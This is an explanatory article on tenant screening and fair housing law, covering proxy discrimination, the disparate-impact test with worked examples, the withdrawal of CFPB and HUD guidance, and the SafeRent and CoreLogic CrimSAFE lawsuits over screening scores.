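In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on consumer finance. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, lists the agency's opinions on name-only matching, background screening and file disclosure among them. In those opinions, the CFPB had said that matching records by name alone was not a reasonable procedure, and that vendors needed procedures to keep out sealed and duplicate records. Vendors also had to tell consumers both the original source of a record and the intermediary that supplied it.

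The CFPB said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The statute still requires accuracy and disclosure, but renters who sue can no longer cite the opinions as the agency's current interpretation of it. The CFPB was still pursuing consumer-reporting cases in June 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025).

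The RentGrow case makes the FTC's position easier to judge. The commissioners voted 2–0 to refer the complaint to the Justice Department, and two of the main allegations, duplicate records and an undisclosed source, concern practices that the CFPB's withdrawn opinions addressed. The FTC evidently still thinks the statute forbids these practices. But its investigation began well before January 2024, so the case is weaker evidence that the agency will open new investigations.

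RentGrow agreed to pay $2.25 million. Under the terms the FTC announced, it must also have procedures to prevent duplicates and must not mislead applicants about whether it has sent landlords an updated report. A federal court has since entered the order, according to GRC Report's *RentGrow to Pay $2.25 Million to Resolve Tenant Screening Allegations*. The payment equals the legal maximum of $4,983 per violation for about 450 violations. RentGrow sells reports to thousands of landlords and management companies, so the required changes to its procedures probably matter more than the money.

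## How neutral screening data can stand in for race

Even an error-free screening report can put one racial group at a disadvantage. *Proxy discrimination* is unequal treatment of a protected group through a neutral-looking variable that correlates with membership in the group. A landlord who never learns an applicant's race may still reject Black applicants more often than white applicants, because low credit scores, eviction filings and some kinds of criminal record are more common among Black applicants.

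### Why a rule can exclude more Black applicants

Sometimes a landlord chooses a variable because it correlates with race. For example, a landlord who does not want Black tenants could refuse everyone whose current address is in a mostly Black neighbourhood. This is illegal disparate treatment even though the rule uses only addresses, but an applicant would need evidence of the landlord's motive to prove it.

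Landlords probably more often choose a variable because it predicts risk, and it also correlates with race. Suppose tenants with low credit scores miss rent more often in every racial group, and a larger share of Black applicants than white applicants have low scores. A minimum score will then exclude a larger share of Black applicants, even if the landlord cares only about whether tenants pay the rent. Disparate-impact claims mostly concern rules like this.

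A group can also lose out because the data omit something relevant. As an invented example, suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants all have a credit score of 580. Those who can show a year of on-time rent have a 5 percent risk of default, and the rest have a 25 percent risk. The score ignores rent payments, so it assigns everyone the average risk:

| | With a year of on-time rent | Without | Actual risk for the group | Risk the score implies |
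|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 white applicants | 25 | 75 | 20% | 15% |
| 100 Black applicants | 75 | 25 | 10% | 15% |

The score overstates the Black applicants' risk by half. The renters who sued SafeRent made a similar argument about housing vouchers.

Deleting race from the data would not help in any of these cases. The landlord with the neighbourhood rule never used race, and the minimum credit score excludes the same people whether or not their files record it. In the invented example, adding race would make the predictions more accurate, changing them to 10 percent for Black applicants and 20 percent for white ones, but a landlord who used those figures would be openly judging people by race. Adding rent payments is lawful, and it improves accuracy more because it separates the reliable payers in both groups from everyone else.

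Removing race from a model's data can make the model rely more heavily on substitutes for it. If landlords file eviction cases sooner against Black tenants, race helps to predict filings, and a model without race will put more weight on whatever correlates with it, such as neighbourhood, even if nobody intended that. A vendor or landlord with no information about race also cannot easily check how a rule affects each racial group.

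### How large the gaps are

The most direct measurement of racial gaps in credit scores uses data from 2003. For its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), the Federal Reserve Board matched about 300,000 credit files to Social Security records, which include race. When it ranked everyone's score from 0 to 100, white people averaged 54, Hispanic people 38 and Black people 26. The gaps may have changed since then, but many later studies have had to guess people's race from their names or neighbourhoods.

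Recent data on evictions is better and comes mostly from the Eviction Lab, a research group at Princeton University. *Racial and Gender Disparities among Evicted Americans* (Hepburn, Louis and Desmond, 2020) covers eviction cases filed in 39 states between 2012 and 2016. Black people made up 19.9 percent of adult renters in the study but 32.7 percent of those whom landlords filed against. The researchers inferred race from names and addresses.

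*A Comprehensive Demographic Profile of the US Evicted Population* (Graetz and colleagues, 2023) linked census records to 38 million eviction cases from 2007 to 2016, which made it possible to count children and other household members not named in the court papers. It found a larger gap. Black people were 18.6 percent of renters, 51.1 percent of those facing an eviction filing and 43.4 percent of those evicted. These shares imply that Black renters faced filings at about 4.6 times the rate of all other renters, and evictions at about 3.4 times the rate. A landlord who counts every filing will therefore tend to exclude Black renters more disproportionately than one who counts only completed evictions.

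In Cook County, Illinois, Black people made up 33 percent of renters between 2010 and 2023 but about 56 percent of those served with eviction papers or evicted, according to the ACLU of Illinois.

The racial gap in criminal records depends on whether the landlord counts convictions or arrests. *The Growth, Scope, and Spatial Distribution of People With Felony Records in the United States* (Shannon and colleagues, 2017) estimated that 33 percent of Black men had a felony conviction in 2010, compared with 8 percent of all adults. That comparison exaggerates the racial gap, because most people with felony convictions are men. Brame and colleagues (2014) compared Black men with white men, using a national survey of young people. They estimated that 49 percent of Black men and 38 percent of white men had been arrested by age 23, excluding minor traffic offences. They found little racial difference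 among women.

### A credit cut-off under the three-step test

Suppose a large landlord requires a credit score of at least 600 and checks nothing else. Over a year, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply, and the landlord accepts 800 of the white applicants and 600 of the Black applicants.

A rejected applicant must first show that the cut-off causes a disproportionate effect. The landlord accepted 60 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of white ones, a ratio of 0.75. Federal hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and lawyers sometimes use that benchmark in housing cases, although it is not a legal threshold there. The disparity looks larger if the applicant compares refusals, because the landlord refused Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones (40 percent versus 20 percent).

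The ratio does not show whether the gap could be chance. For that, a statistician would divide the difference in acceptance rates by the difference that chance alone typically produces:

z = (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ √(0.70 × 0.30 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 9.8

Here 0.70 is the acceptance rate for all 2,000 applicants, and the denominator is about 0.02, or two percentage points. Courts are usually suspicious of a z above two or three, so 9.8 rules out chance for practical purposes. A small landlord who accepted 16 of 20 white applicants and 12 of 20 Black applicants would have the same ratio, 0.75, but a z of only 1.4. An applicant suing that landlord would probably need broader statistics, such as credit scores among renters in the area.

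She would also have to show that the cut-off caused the gap. This is easy here because the cut-off is the landlord's only rule. If the landlord had also required a minimum income, that rule might have caused some of the refusals.

At the second step, the landlord must justify the cut-off. Suppose it used to accept everyone, and its old records show that 6 percent of tenants with scores of 600 or more defaulted, against 15 percent of those with lower scores. The cut-off then has a real purpose, because it would reduce the default rate from 8.7 percent to 6 percent. The applicant could answer that 85 percent of the people it excludes would have paid. A judge would decide whether that makes the rule unnecessary, but assume the landlord wins this step.

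The applicant can still win at the third step by finding a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose 110 of the white applicants and 240 of the Black applicants below the cut-off can show a year of on-time rent, and 6 percent of these 350 people would default. The choices would look like this:

| Rule | White applicants accepted | Black applicants accepted | Ratio | Default rate among those accepted |
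|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 600 or more | 800 | 600 | 0.75 | 6.0% |
| No minimum score | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 8.7% |
| Score of 600 or more, or a year of on-time rent | 910 | 840 | 0.92 | 6.0% |

Abolishing the minimum would remove the gap, but the landlord could object to losing more rent. Accepting proof of rent payments keeps the default rate unchanged but leaves a gap of seven percentage points. That remaining gap does not defeat the applicant's argument, because an alternative only has to be less discriminatory.

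The example assumes that someone knows how applicants below the cut-off would have behaved, which helps both sides. If the landlord has always enforced the cut-off, nobody knows this. The side with the burden of proof is then likely to lose, and at the third step of the federal test the applicant has that burden.

### Whether predicting unpaid rent is enough

Landlords have a good argument that they should be allowed to use any information that accurately predicts unpaid rent. If they ignore such information, they lose money or charge their other tenants more, and someone who rents out two apartments may not be able to cover the loss when one tenant doesn't pay. Even New Jersey's rules, which are stricter than the federal test, list collecting rent on time as an example of a legitimate interest.

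The Federal Reserve's study gives this argument some support. Federal Reserve staff rebuilt a credit-scoring model in ways that removed the influence of race on the weights, and the scores barely changed. They concluded that the credit variables were not standing in for race. Black borrowers also defaulted somewhat more often than their scores predicted, so on average the scores did not overstate their risk.

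But the study was about loans, and someone may pay the rent first and let a credit card go unpaid. An average can also hide mistakes about individuals. Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly Is Noise?* that credit scores predicted default less reliably for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contained less information. Letting the model use race would have done little to fix this.

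A landlord with a legitimate interest can still lose at the third step, as in the worked example. The argument for accurate prediction is a convincing answer to a demand that landlords ignore credit altogether, but it is a much weaker defence of an automatic cut-off that nobody has compared with alternatives, or of a rule that counts dismissed eviction cases.

### Suits over landlords' blanket rules

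Many of the suits have challenged rules that landlords wrote themselves, such as refusing anyone with a criminal record. These rules are easier to contest than a score because they are public or at least easy to state, and nobody has to work out a vendor's formula.

In *Fortune Society v. Sandcastle Towers*, an organisation that helps people leaving prison find housing sued the owners of a 917-unit apartment complex in Queens, New York, for allegedly banning tenants with criminal records. The Justice Department filed a brief in 2016 to help the court assess whether such a policy has unlawful discriminatory effects, according to its case summary, *Fortune Society Inc. v. Sandcastle Towers Housing Development Fund Corp. et al*. The Fair Housing Act does not forbid landlords to consider criminal records, so the dispute was about how this landlord used them.

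In July 2019 the judge refused to decide the case for the landlord without a trial. Three months later the owners settled for $1,187,500, according to Relman Colfax, the law firm that represented Fortune. They had sold the building and no longer owned rental property, so the settlement could change little at Sandcastle. No court ruled on whether the ban was justified. The judge's decision still mattered to other groups because it rejected the argument that the policy had not harmed Fortune itself (Relman Colfax, 2019).

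Other companies have settled similar cases. In 2023, iAfford NY, which screens applicants for affordable housing in New York, agreed to pay a nonprofit $500,000 and not to enforce a ban on people with criminal records, according to Monterose (2023), *Housing Marketer Settles Nonprofit's Discrimination Suit*. In Washington, D.C., the property company AIR agreed to stop rejecting applicants for criminal records more than seven years old or evictions more than three years old, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *D.C. Civil Rights Group Settles Tenant Screening Discrimination Case*. Local law already restricted some of AIR's alleged practices, so the plaintiff could rely on more than disparate impact.

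Challenges to rules about eviction history have produced less. In July 2023, HOPE Fair Housing Center, an Illinois nonprofit, filed a complaint with HUD over Oak Park Apartments' refusal to rent to people with any eviction history (*HOPE Fair Housing Center v. Oak Park Apartments*). HOPE Fair Housing Center's *Housing Discrimination Complaint* (2023) objects that the policy ignored how a case ended, how old it was and why the landlord had filed it. Within days, the company, which owned more than 65 buildings, added qualifications about evictions and bankruptcy to the policy, according to the Wednesday Journal (2023), a local newspaper. HUD does not seem to have announced a finding.

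Legal Aid Chicago took a similar complaint to federal court against Hunter Properties, which had announced on its website that "Prior eviction filings will result in denial". The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that this policy disproportionately excludes Black people, and Black women in particular. It also alleges that the policy made Legal Aid's work of sealing clients' eviction records pointless. In January 2025, Hunter asked the court to dismiss the amended complaint, and no final judgment appears to be public.

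### HUD's guidance and proposed repeal

HUD once supported claims like these. In 2016 its guidance endorsed Fortune's legal theory. In 2022 it advised landlords to consider how serious and how recent an offence was instead of banning everyone with a record. In 2024 it extended its advice to screening software and to credit and eviction records. It said that the Fair Housing Act covers screening companies as well as landlords, and advised both to use criteria relevant to whether someone would be a good tenant, tell applicants what those were, and let them challenge negative information. It also recommended testing complex models for discriminatory effects and looking for less discriminatory versions.

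HUD withdrew the 2022 and 2024 documents on 17 September 2025, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, which Calkins and Walz wrote for the National Apartment Association, the landlords' trade group. The advocacy group NLIHC includes the 2016 guidance in a separate list of withdrawn documents in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*. Guidance never bound the courts, so landlords' legal duties have not changed, but landlords and vendors have lost an official description of how to meet them.

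The day before the September withdrawal, HUD told its staff in a memo to prioritise cases with strong evidence of intentional discrimination. The memo listed "screening for felony convictions" among the "novel and tenuous theories" that HUD would no longer prioritise, as quoted in American Banker's *Democratic AGs sue HUD over fair housing guidance*. In November, HUD sent public housing authorities and owners stricter requirements for criminal screening.

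In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation. In February, 24 attorneys general objected, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Joins Coalition Opposing Rollback of Crucial Fair Housing Regulations* (2026). In August, HUD published a supplement that would also remove disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. The public had 60 days to comment on the supplement. As of early December, HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule.

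Under the three-step test, a difference in outcomes between groups is not enough by itself to win a case. HUD therefore described its own rules poorly in its January proposal, when it complained that they presume discrimination whenever outcomes differ.

In its August supplement, HUD makes a more serious argument about equal treatment. It says that an organisation that wants to avoid liability has to count its results by race, and may then treat individuals differently to even out those results. A landlord who lowered the credit cut-off only for Black applicants would be breaking the law. But the less discriminatory alternative in the worked example applies to everyone who can show a year of on-time rent, whatever their race.

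HUD also relies on a 2001 Supreme Court decision, *Alexander v. Sandoval*, which treated Title VI as forbidding only intentional discrimination. That reasoning does not apply to the Fair Housing Act, because the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. HUD's constitutional argument could apply to the Act, but only if the courts accept it.

### What courts and states still enforce

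Private lawsuits therefore remain possible. Calkins and Walz told landlords that HUD and the Justice Department were "extremely unlikely" to bring new disparate-impact cases, but that renters and advocacy groups could still sue. They advised landlords to keep complying with the law. Lehman expects courts to rely more on their own circuits' precedents if HUD deletes its regulation, so the same credit rule might be legal in some parts of the country but not others. The uncertainty would also make cases more expensive, which matters most to renters who cannot afford a lawyer.

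The groups that usually help those renters have lost capacity. Private fair housing organisations and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). The alliance says federal attempts to cut funding forced most groups to reduce services and some to close temporarily, so the decline does not show that discrimination fell. The count covers every kind of housing complaint, more than half of them about disability, and leaves out complaints made to HUD, which refused to share its data.

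States have their own civil rights laws, and a federal repeal does not change them. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which encourages organisations to collect data on their own practices. They represent Massachusetts, Maryland, New York, California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. The guidance creates no new rights or duties, so it mainly serves as a warning that these offices still intend to bring cases.

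New Jersey, which is not among the fourteen, has gone further by writing detailed requirements into binding regulations. Its Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. An applicant must still prove, with more than speculation, that a landlord's rule has a disproportionate effect. If she does, the landlord must show that the rule is necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same purpose. The landlord can do this by explaining which options it considered and why it chose the one it did.

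In the worked example, that would relieve the applicant of the most difficult part of the case, proving how people below the cut-off would have paid their rent. The landlord would instead have to explain why it had rejected other ways of judging them, which would be hard if it had never considered any.

Under the regulations, a landlord may be unable to justify automatically refusing people who have no credit score or a score below a minimum. An individual assessment that considers evidence such as a year of on-time rent is likely to be a less discriminatory alternative. Bans based on arrests without a conviction or on sealed records are probably unjustified, as are bans on everyone with a conviction. If a minimum-income rule disadvantages people with vouchers, the landlord can justify it only by applying it to the tenant's share of the rent. For example, if a voucher pays $1,500 of a $2,000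 rent, a landlord who requires income of three times the rent would ask for $1,500 a month, three times the tenant's $500 share, instead of $6,000.

If a landlord's policy relies on an outside company's product and has a disparate impact, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights requires the landlord to take reasonable steps to ensure that the product complies with state law. That would be difficult for a landlord who receives only a score and doesn't ask the vendor what went into it.

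## The SafeRent case: a score that left out housing vouchers

In May 2021, Mary Louis applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands in Massachusetts, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2022), which later represented her. Louis, a Black woman in her fifties, had a housing voucher that covered about 69 percent of her rent, according to her lawyers' *Amended Complaint* (2022). Metropolitan Management Group, which managed the building, turned her down. It told her by letter that the outside service it used had "denied" her tenancy and that her SafeRent score was below the minimum.

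Louis offered references from a landlord and an employer. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She eventually rented an apartment that cost $200 a month more and, she alleged, was in an area with more crime. Her son found it on Facebook Marketplace, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

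Louis and Monica Douglas, another Black woman with a voucher, sued in federal court in Massachusetts in May 2022. A different management company had refused Douglas after SafeRent's screening flagged her credit history and a landlord-tenant court record. Douglas appealed with the help of a housing group and got the apartment. Community Action Agency of Somerville, a nonprofit that helps low-income renters, also joined the suit. SafeRent was formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, the defendant in the CrimSAFE case, but the two cases concern different products.

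### What a voucher changes

Judge Angel Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, summarised the plaintiffs' account of the score. They said SafeRent calculated it from credit history, bankruptcy records, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history, without considering vouchers.

A voucher covers, on average, more than 73 percent of the rent, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the firms that represented the plaintiffs. If the rent is $2,000 and the voucher pays 73 percent, the landlord gets $1,460 from the local housing agency and $540 from the tenant. SafeRent scored the applicant as if she had to pay the whole $2,000 herself.

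An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose two applicants each have a 10 percent chance of a failed lease, in which the tenant pays nothing for three months and the landlord spends $4,000 on legal costs and repairs:

| | No voucher | Voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of unpaid rent | $6,000 | $1,620 |
| Legal costs and repairs | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Loss if the lease fails | $10,000 | $5,620 |
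| Average loss at a 10 percent risk | $1,000 | $562 |

The voucher holder would cost the landlord more on average than the other applicant only if her lease had more than about an 18 percent chance of failing. The voucher cuts the loss by 44 percent rather than 73 because it does not pay for lawyers or repairs. The example assumes that the agency keeps paying throughout. But a voucher may also make a lease less likely to fail, since voucher holders can ask to be excused from the minimum rent if they lose a job or suffer certain other hardships.

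Whether SafeRent made a mistake by leaving vouchers out depends partly on what the score was supposed to predict. If it predicted only whether a tenant would owe anything, both applicants might deserve the same score, and the landlord should have set a lower minimum for the one with the voucher. If it predicted how much the landlord would lose, the omission was a serious error. A landlord choosing a minimum could not easily tell from SafeRent's public description which of these the score predicted.

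### The discrimination argument and SafeRent's answers

The federal claim depended on race and national origin because the Fair Housing Act does not protect voucher holders as such. Massachusetts law forbids discrimination based on an applicant's source of income, so the plaintiffs could bring a second claim about vouchers themselves. Although they alleged that the score harmed Black and Hispanic applicants generally, they sued only on behalf of people with vouchers.

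The plaintiffs first argued that SafeRent relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to renting. SafeRent answered that credit history was only one part of the formula, so a racial gap in credit did not prove a gap in SafeRent scores. Kelley pointed out that bankruptcies, past-due accounts and payment performance also contribute to credit history, and that even an eviction can result from unpaid rent. She declined to penalise the plaintiffs for not stating weights that SafeRent kept secret. That was fair at the start of a lawsuit, but at trial the plaintiffs would probably have needed the weights or a large set of actual scores.

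The plaintiffs also argued that the groups they represented tend to have worse credit. In October 2021, the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Lenders would have classed 45.1 percent of Black consumers as subprime, compared with 31.5 percent of Hispanic consumers and 18.3 percent of white consumers. Voucher holders must have low incomes to qualify, and people with low incomes often have lower scores.

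SafeRent objected that none of these figures showed who had been refused housing, and Metropolitan added that none described applicants to its own buildings. But Kelley thought it reasonable to infer that a policy based on credit would exclude more people from groups with worse credit. These objections would have been harder to dismiss at trial, particularly for the race claim. The national medians compare people at every income level, while everyone in the proposed classes had a low income, so the racial gap among voucher holders could be much smaller than 113 points. The plaintiffs' figures did not measure that gap.

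The plaintiffs also had to connect low scores to refusals. SafeRent said that landlords decided whom to accept. The plaintiffs replied that SafeRent effectively controlled the outcome, because landlords chose a minimum score without knowing how scores were calculated and could not change the formula. Metropolitan, which had set its own minimum, told Louis that it could not override the result, but the company that refused Douglas changed its mind. Kelley found it enough at this stage that the refusals could be traced to SafeRent, even if landlords also played a part.

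Finally, the plaintiffs argued that the harm was unjustified because credit history poorly predicts whether a landlord will get paid when an agency covers most of the rent. Community Action Agency of Somerville said it often met clients with "excellent tenancy histories" who had unrelated debts. SafeRent and Metropolitan answered that the plaintiffs had to show the score was an "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barrier, and cited HUD guidance on using credit history. Kelley held that the plaintiffs did not have to show this in a complaint, and also that they had alleged facts suggesting the reliance on credit was arbitrary.

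This last point was the plaintiffs' most persuasive, but also the one on which evidence would have mattered most. A voucher guarantees the agency's share of the rent, but not the tenant's. Someone who has fallen behind on other bills might fall behind on $540 too, or damage the apartment. SafeRent could have tested this by comparing the scores of voucher holders who kept up with their share with the scores of those who did not. If the scores were about the same, the plaintiffs would have had a very strong case. If the tenants who fell behind had much lower scores, SafeRent could have argued that the score was useful, and the dispute would have turned to whether a less discriminatory method would work as well.

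### Which claims survived

The Justice Department and HUD filed a statement of interest on 9 January 2023. They set out what a plaintiff must plead in a disparate-impact case and argued that the Fair Housing Act applies to companies that screen tenants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*. The vendors' trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association, filed a brief supporting SafeRent.

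SafeRent's broadest defence was that the Act did not cover it because it was not a landlord. Kelley rejected this on 26 July 2023, because the Act forbids making housing unavailable because of race and nothing in its wording limits liability to those who make the final decision. She said a ruling in the company's favour in the CrimSAFE case, issued six days earlier, was different because it followed a trial and involved another product.

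State law was less straightforward, because the Massachusetts provisions list the kinds of people and businesses they apply to. Kelley relied on a separate provision that forbids aiding or abetting discrimination. The results were:

| Claim | Against SafeRent | Against Metropolitan (Louis only) |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national-origin discrimination, Fair Housing Act | Survived | Survived |
| Race discrimination, Massachusetts law | Survived | Survived |
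| Source-of-income discrimination, Massachusetts law | Survived | Survived |
| Unfair business practices, Massachusetts consumer law | Dismissed | Not brought |

The consumer-law claim failed because such claims generally require egregious conduct, and the plaintiffs had not alleged facts suggesting that SafeRent acted unethically or oppressively in creating and selling the score. The discrimination claims did not require such conduct.

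The ruling established that the plaintiffs had a plausible case. The two sides met a mediator in November 2023 instead of formally gathering evidence, and reached an outline settlement in December.

### The settlement

Kelley approved the final settlement on 20 November 2024. It covered two overlapping classes, both limited to people with publicly funded vouchers who were refused housing in Massachusetts because of a SafeRent score. The income-based class included all such applicants from 25 May 2021. The race-based class included only Black and Hispanic applicants but began a year earlier. Both periods ended on 25 April 2024, the date of the court's *Order Certifying the Classes for Settlement Purposes and Directing Notice of Settlement* (2024).

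The headline figure of $2.275 million is the most SafeRent could owe under the class settlement, including lawyers' fees. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) put $1,175,000 into a fund for the classes and allowed up to $1,100,000 for their lawyers. The court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Attorneys' Fees and Costs* (2024) awarded the full amount, with $1,077,547.68 for fees and $22,452.32 for costs. SafeRent settled separately with Community Action Agency of Somerville, and the $2.275 million excludes that payment.

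Louis and Douglas each received $10,000 from the class fund for representing the others. The fund also paid for administration, which Epiq, the company handling the claims, projected would cost $110,000 to $135,000, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024). That would leave a little over $1 million. SafeRent had estimated that the classes contained 3,300 to 4,200 people. If all of them had filed claims, the average payment would have been roughly $240 to $320, less than two months of the extra rent that Louis was paying. Those who filed probably received more, because class members often don't file claims. Anyone who belonged to both classes received one and a half shares.

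The restrictions on SafeRent last five years and depend on which of its three scoring models a landlord uses:

- If a landlord uses the "affordable" model, which many use for applicants with vouchers, SafeRent may not provide a score or a recommendation based on one. It sends the underlying records instead.
- If a landlord uses the "market" or "no-credit" model, it must certify that the applicant does not currently have a voucher. Without that certification, SafeRent again sends only the records.

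SafeRent must also explain these changes and the differences between the models to landlords. It may provide a new tenant-screening score for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation that both sides accept, has found the score valid for voucher holders. Cohen Milstein announced that this requirement would apply "after five years", but the agreement applies it during the five years.

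The classes covered only Massachusetts, and Cohen Milstein describes the settlement as protecting voucher holders there. But the terms restricting SafeRent's products don't mention a state, so they seem to apply to its customers everywhere.

### What the public never learned about the score

SafeRent gave the plaintiffs' lawyers documents explaining how the score works and what each of the three models does, on the condition that only the lawyers could see them. The public record therefore doesn't show the weights or how the "affordable" model differed from the other two. The  second omission is notable because the case was about low-income renters.

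SafeRent did not record applicants' race or whether they had vouchers. Its records included more than 18,000 Massachusetts applications that scored too low for an "accept" recommendation between May 2020 and September 2023, but the company had to estimate how many applicants belonged to the classes. Without voucher data, it also could not have checked directly whether its score worked equally well for people with vouchers.

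No court decided whether the score caused a racial disparity, whether SafeRent could justify using credit history for voucher holders, or whether a fairer alternative existed. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, and the court's *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that the settlement is not evidence that the allegations were true.

Metropolitan did not sign the agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, describes the settlement as resolving the claims against both companies, but the final order dismisses only those against SafeRent. The plaintiffs' lawyers had said that an individual claim against Metropolitan was being negotiated separately.

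### How much the remedy changes

For voucher holders, the settlement removes a score that left out a large part of their ability to pay. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they could not have won stronger restrictions at trial. Seeing the records may also make some landlords more lenient. In So's experiment with simulated applicants, landlords accepted more people with eviction or criminal records when they saw the details instead of a risk label. But all of So's applicants had "fair" credit, so the experiment does not show how landlords would treat someone with Louis's debts.

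A large exception in the agreement lets SafeRent send a landlord an ordinary credit score for a voucher holder, such as a FICO score, as long as it names the company that produced the score. A landlord could then refuse Louis because her credit score was below 600, again without considering her voucher. The plaintiffs' evidence of racial disparities was about ordinary credit scores, so the exception leaves much of the problem they described in place. An applicant could still sue the landlord, but she would have to start a new case.

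Applicants without vouchers gain little. A Black applicant with a low-paid job, no voucher and the same debts as Louis can still get a low SafeRent score and a recommendation to decline. The argument that credit history disadvantages Black applicants also applies to her, but her case would be harder to win. No agency guarantees most of her rent, so she would need other evidence that the score misjudged her, such as a long record of paying on time.

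Another solution would be to keep the score and base it on the tenant's share of the rent. The agreement allows this if an outside organisation validates the new score, but it does not define "valid". A score might predict missed payments accurately among voucher holders and still exclude far more Black applicants than white ones. The validators would need to test both accuracy and racial disparity, using data on race and vouchers that SafeRent did not keep.

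The restrictions also depend on landlords telling the truth. SafeRent must ask for the certification but does not have to investigate whether an applicant has a voucher. A landlord who wants a score could certify falsely, or carelessly tick the box for everyone. An applicant who suspected this would struggle to prove it unless she learned that the landlord had received a score.

There is little public evidence on whether SafeRent and its customers have complied. The company had to make the changes within a year of signing the agreement, or by about the end of March 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse recorded no further developments as of May 2025. That is weak evidence of compliance, because only about two months had passed since the deadline and applicants would have trouble noticing violations. The court can enforce the agreement for five years after SafeRent confirms the changes,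 which would be until about March 2030 if the company confirmed them at the deadline.

Even perfect compliance would not stop a landlord from rejecting voucher holders for other reasons. The July 2026 voucher complaints against Greystar are a useful comparison because such a dispute need not involve a score. If a leasing agent says a building does not take vouchers, an applicant can challenge that statement without knowing any vendor's formula. She would need a record of the conversation. Because the Fair Housing Act does not specifically protect voucher holders, she would also need either a state or local law that does or evidence of discrimination on a ground the Act covers.

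## When a screening company is responsible for a landlord's refusal

SafeRent settled before any court had decided whether its score caused anyone's refusal. The case over CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal-records filter, went through a trial and an appeal on that question, and CoreLogic won. The judges attributed the decision to the landlord, and how far the ruling protects other vendors depends on their reasons.

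### A shoplifting charge and a sticky note

In July 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo with a brain injury and unable to walk, talk or look after himself, according to Judge Vanessa Bryant's (2023) post-trial account in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*. A Connecticut court made his mother, Carmen Arroyo, his conservator, with legal authority to act for him. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home, and she asked to move with him into a two-bedroom apartment in her building, ArtSpace Windham.

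WinnResidential, a company with more than 120,000 apartments nationwide, managed the building. On 26 April its on-site manager entered Mikhail's details into CoreLogic's system. The credit result was "Accept with Conditions". The criminal result was "Record(s) Found", with an instruction to verify that the records applied to him and follow the building's screening policies. The manager could not see the records, so she could not verify that they were his. She told Carmen Arroyo that WinnResidential had refused the application and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

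WinnResidential also produced a refusal letter, which Arroyo never received. The letter stated that CoreLogic had not made the decision and could not give specific reasons for it, yet WinnResidential's employee was sending Arroyo to CoreLogic for an explanation.

Arroyo learned the reason eight months later, after she sought help from the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit. Mikhail had a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from July 2014, when he was 20. In an earlier ruling in the same case, Bryant (2020) noted that it was a first offence, less serious than a misdemeanour, and involved goods worth under $150. Arroyo sent Mikhail's medical history to the Pennsylvania court, which wrote to her in April 2017 to confirm that the charge had been withdrawn.

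By then she had filed a disability complaint against WinnResidential with a state commission. The company replied that it did not know the facts behind CoreLogic's findings, but had "trust" in the results and based its decisions on them. This was misleading, because its executives could open the full record. In June 2017, ten days after a hearing, WinnResidential accepted Mikhail, who had spent more than an extra year in the nursing home. WinnResidential and ArtSpace later agreed to pay $50,000 and train staff in fair housing law.

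The Arroyos and the Center sued CoreLogic in 2018. Cohen Milstein's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center et al v CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* describes the suit as an attempt to make screening companies follow fair housing law when they "functionally make rental decisions" for landlords. The main claim was that CrimSAFE disproportionately excluded Latino and Black applicants.

### Who set the criteria

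A landlord configures CrimSAFE by filling in a grid with 36 rows for types of offence and four columns for felony convictions, other convictions, felony charges and other charges. In each of the 144 boxes, the landlord enters a *lookback period*, the number of years for which such a record counts against an applicant.

WinnResidential's settings counted any theft charge from the previous three years, and Mikhail's was 21 months old. If WinnResidential had set the limit at one year, CrimSAFE would not have flagged him. On 4 April 2016, HUD advised that landlords could not justify excluding people over arrests that had not led to convictions. CoreLogic emailed its customers about the guidance on 15 April and suggested that they review their policies with lawyers. WinnResidential changed its settings in May and July, after it had refused Mikhail.

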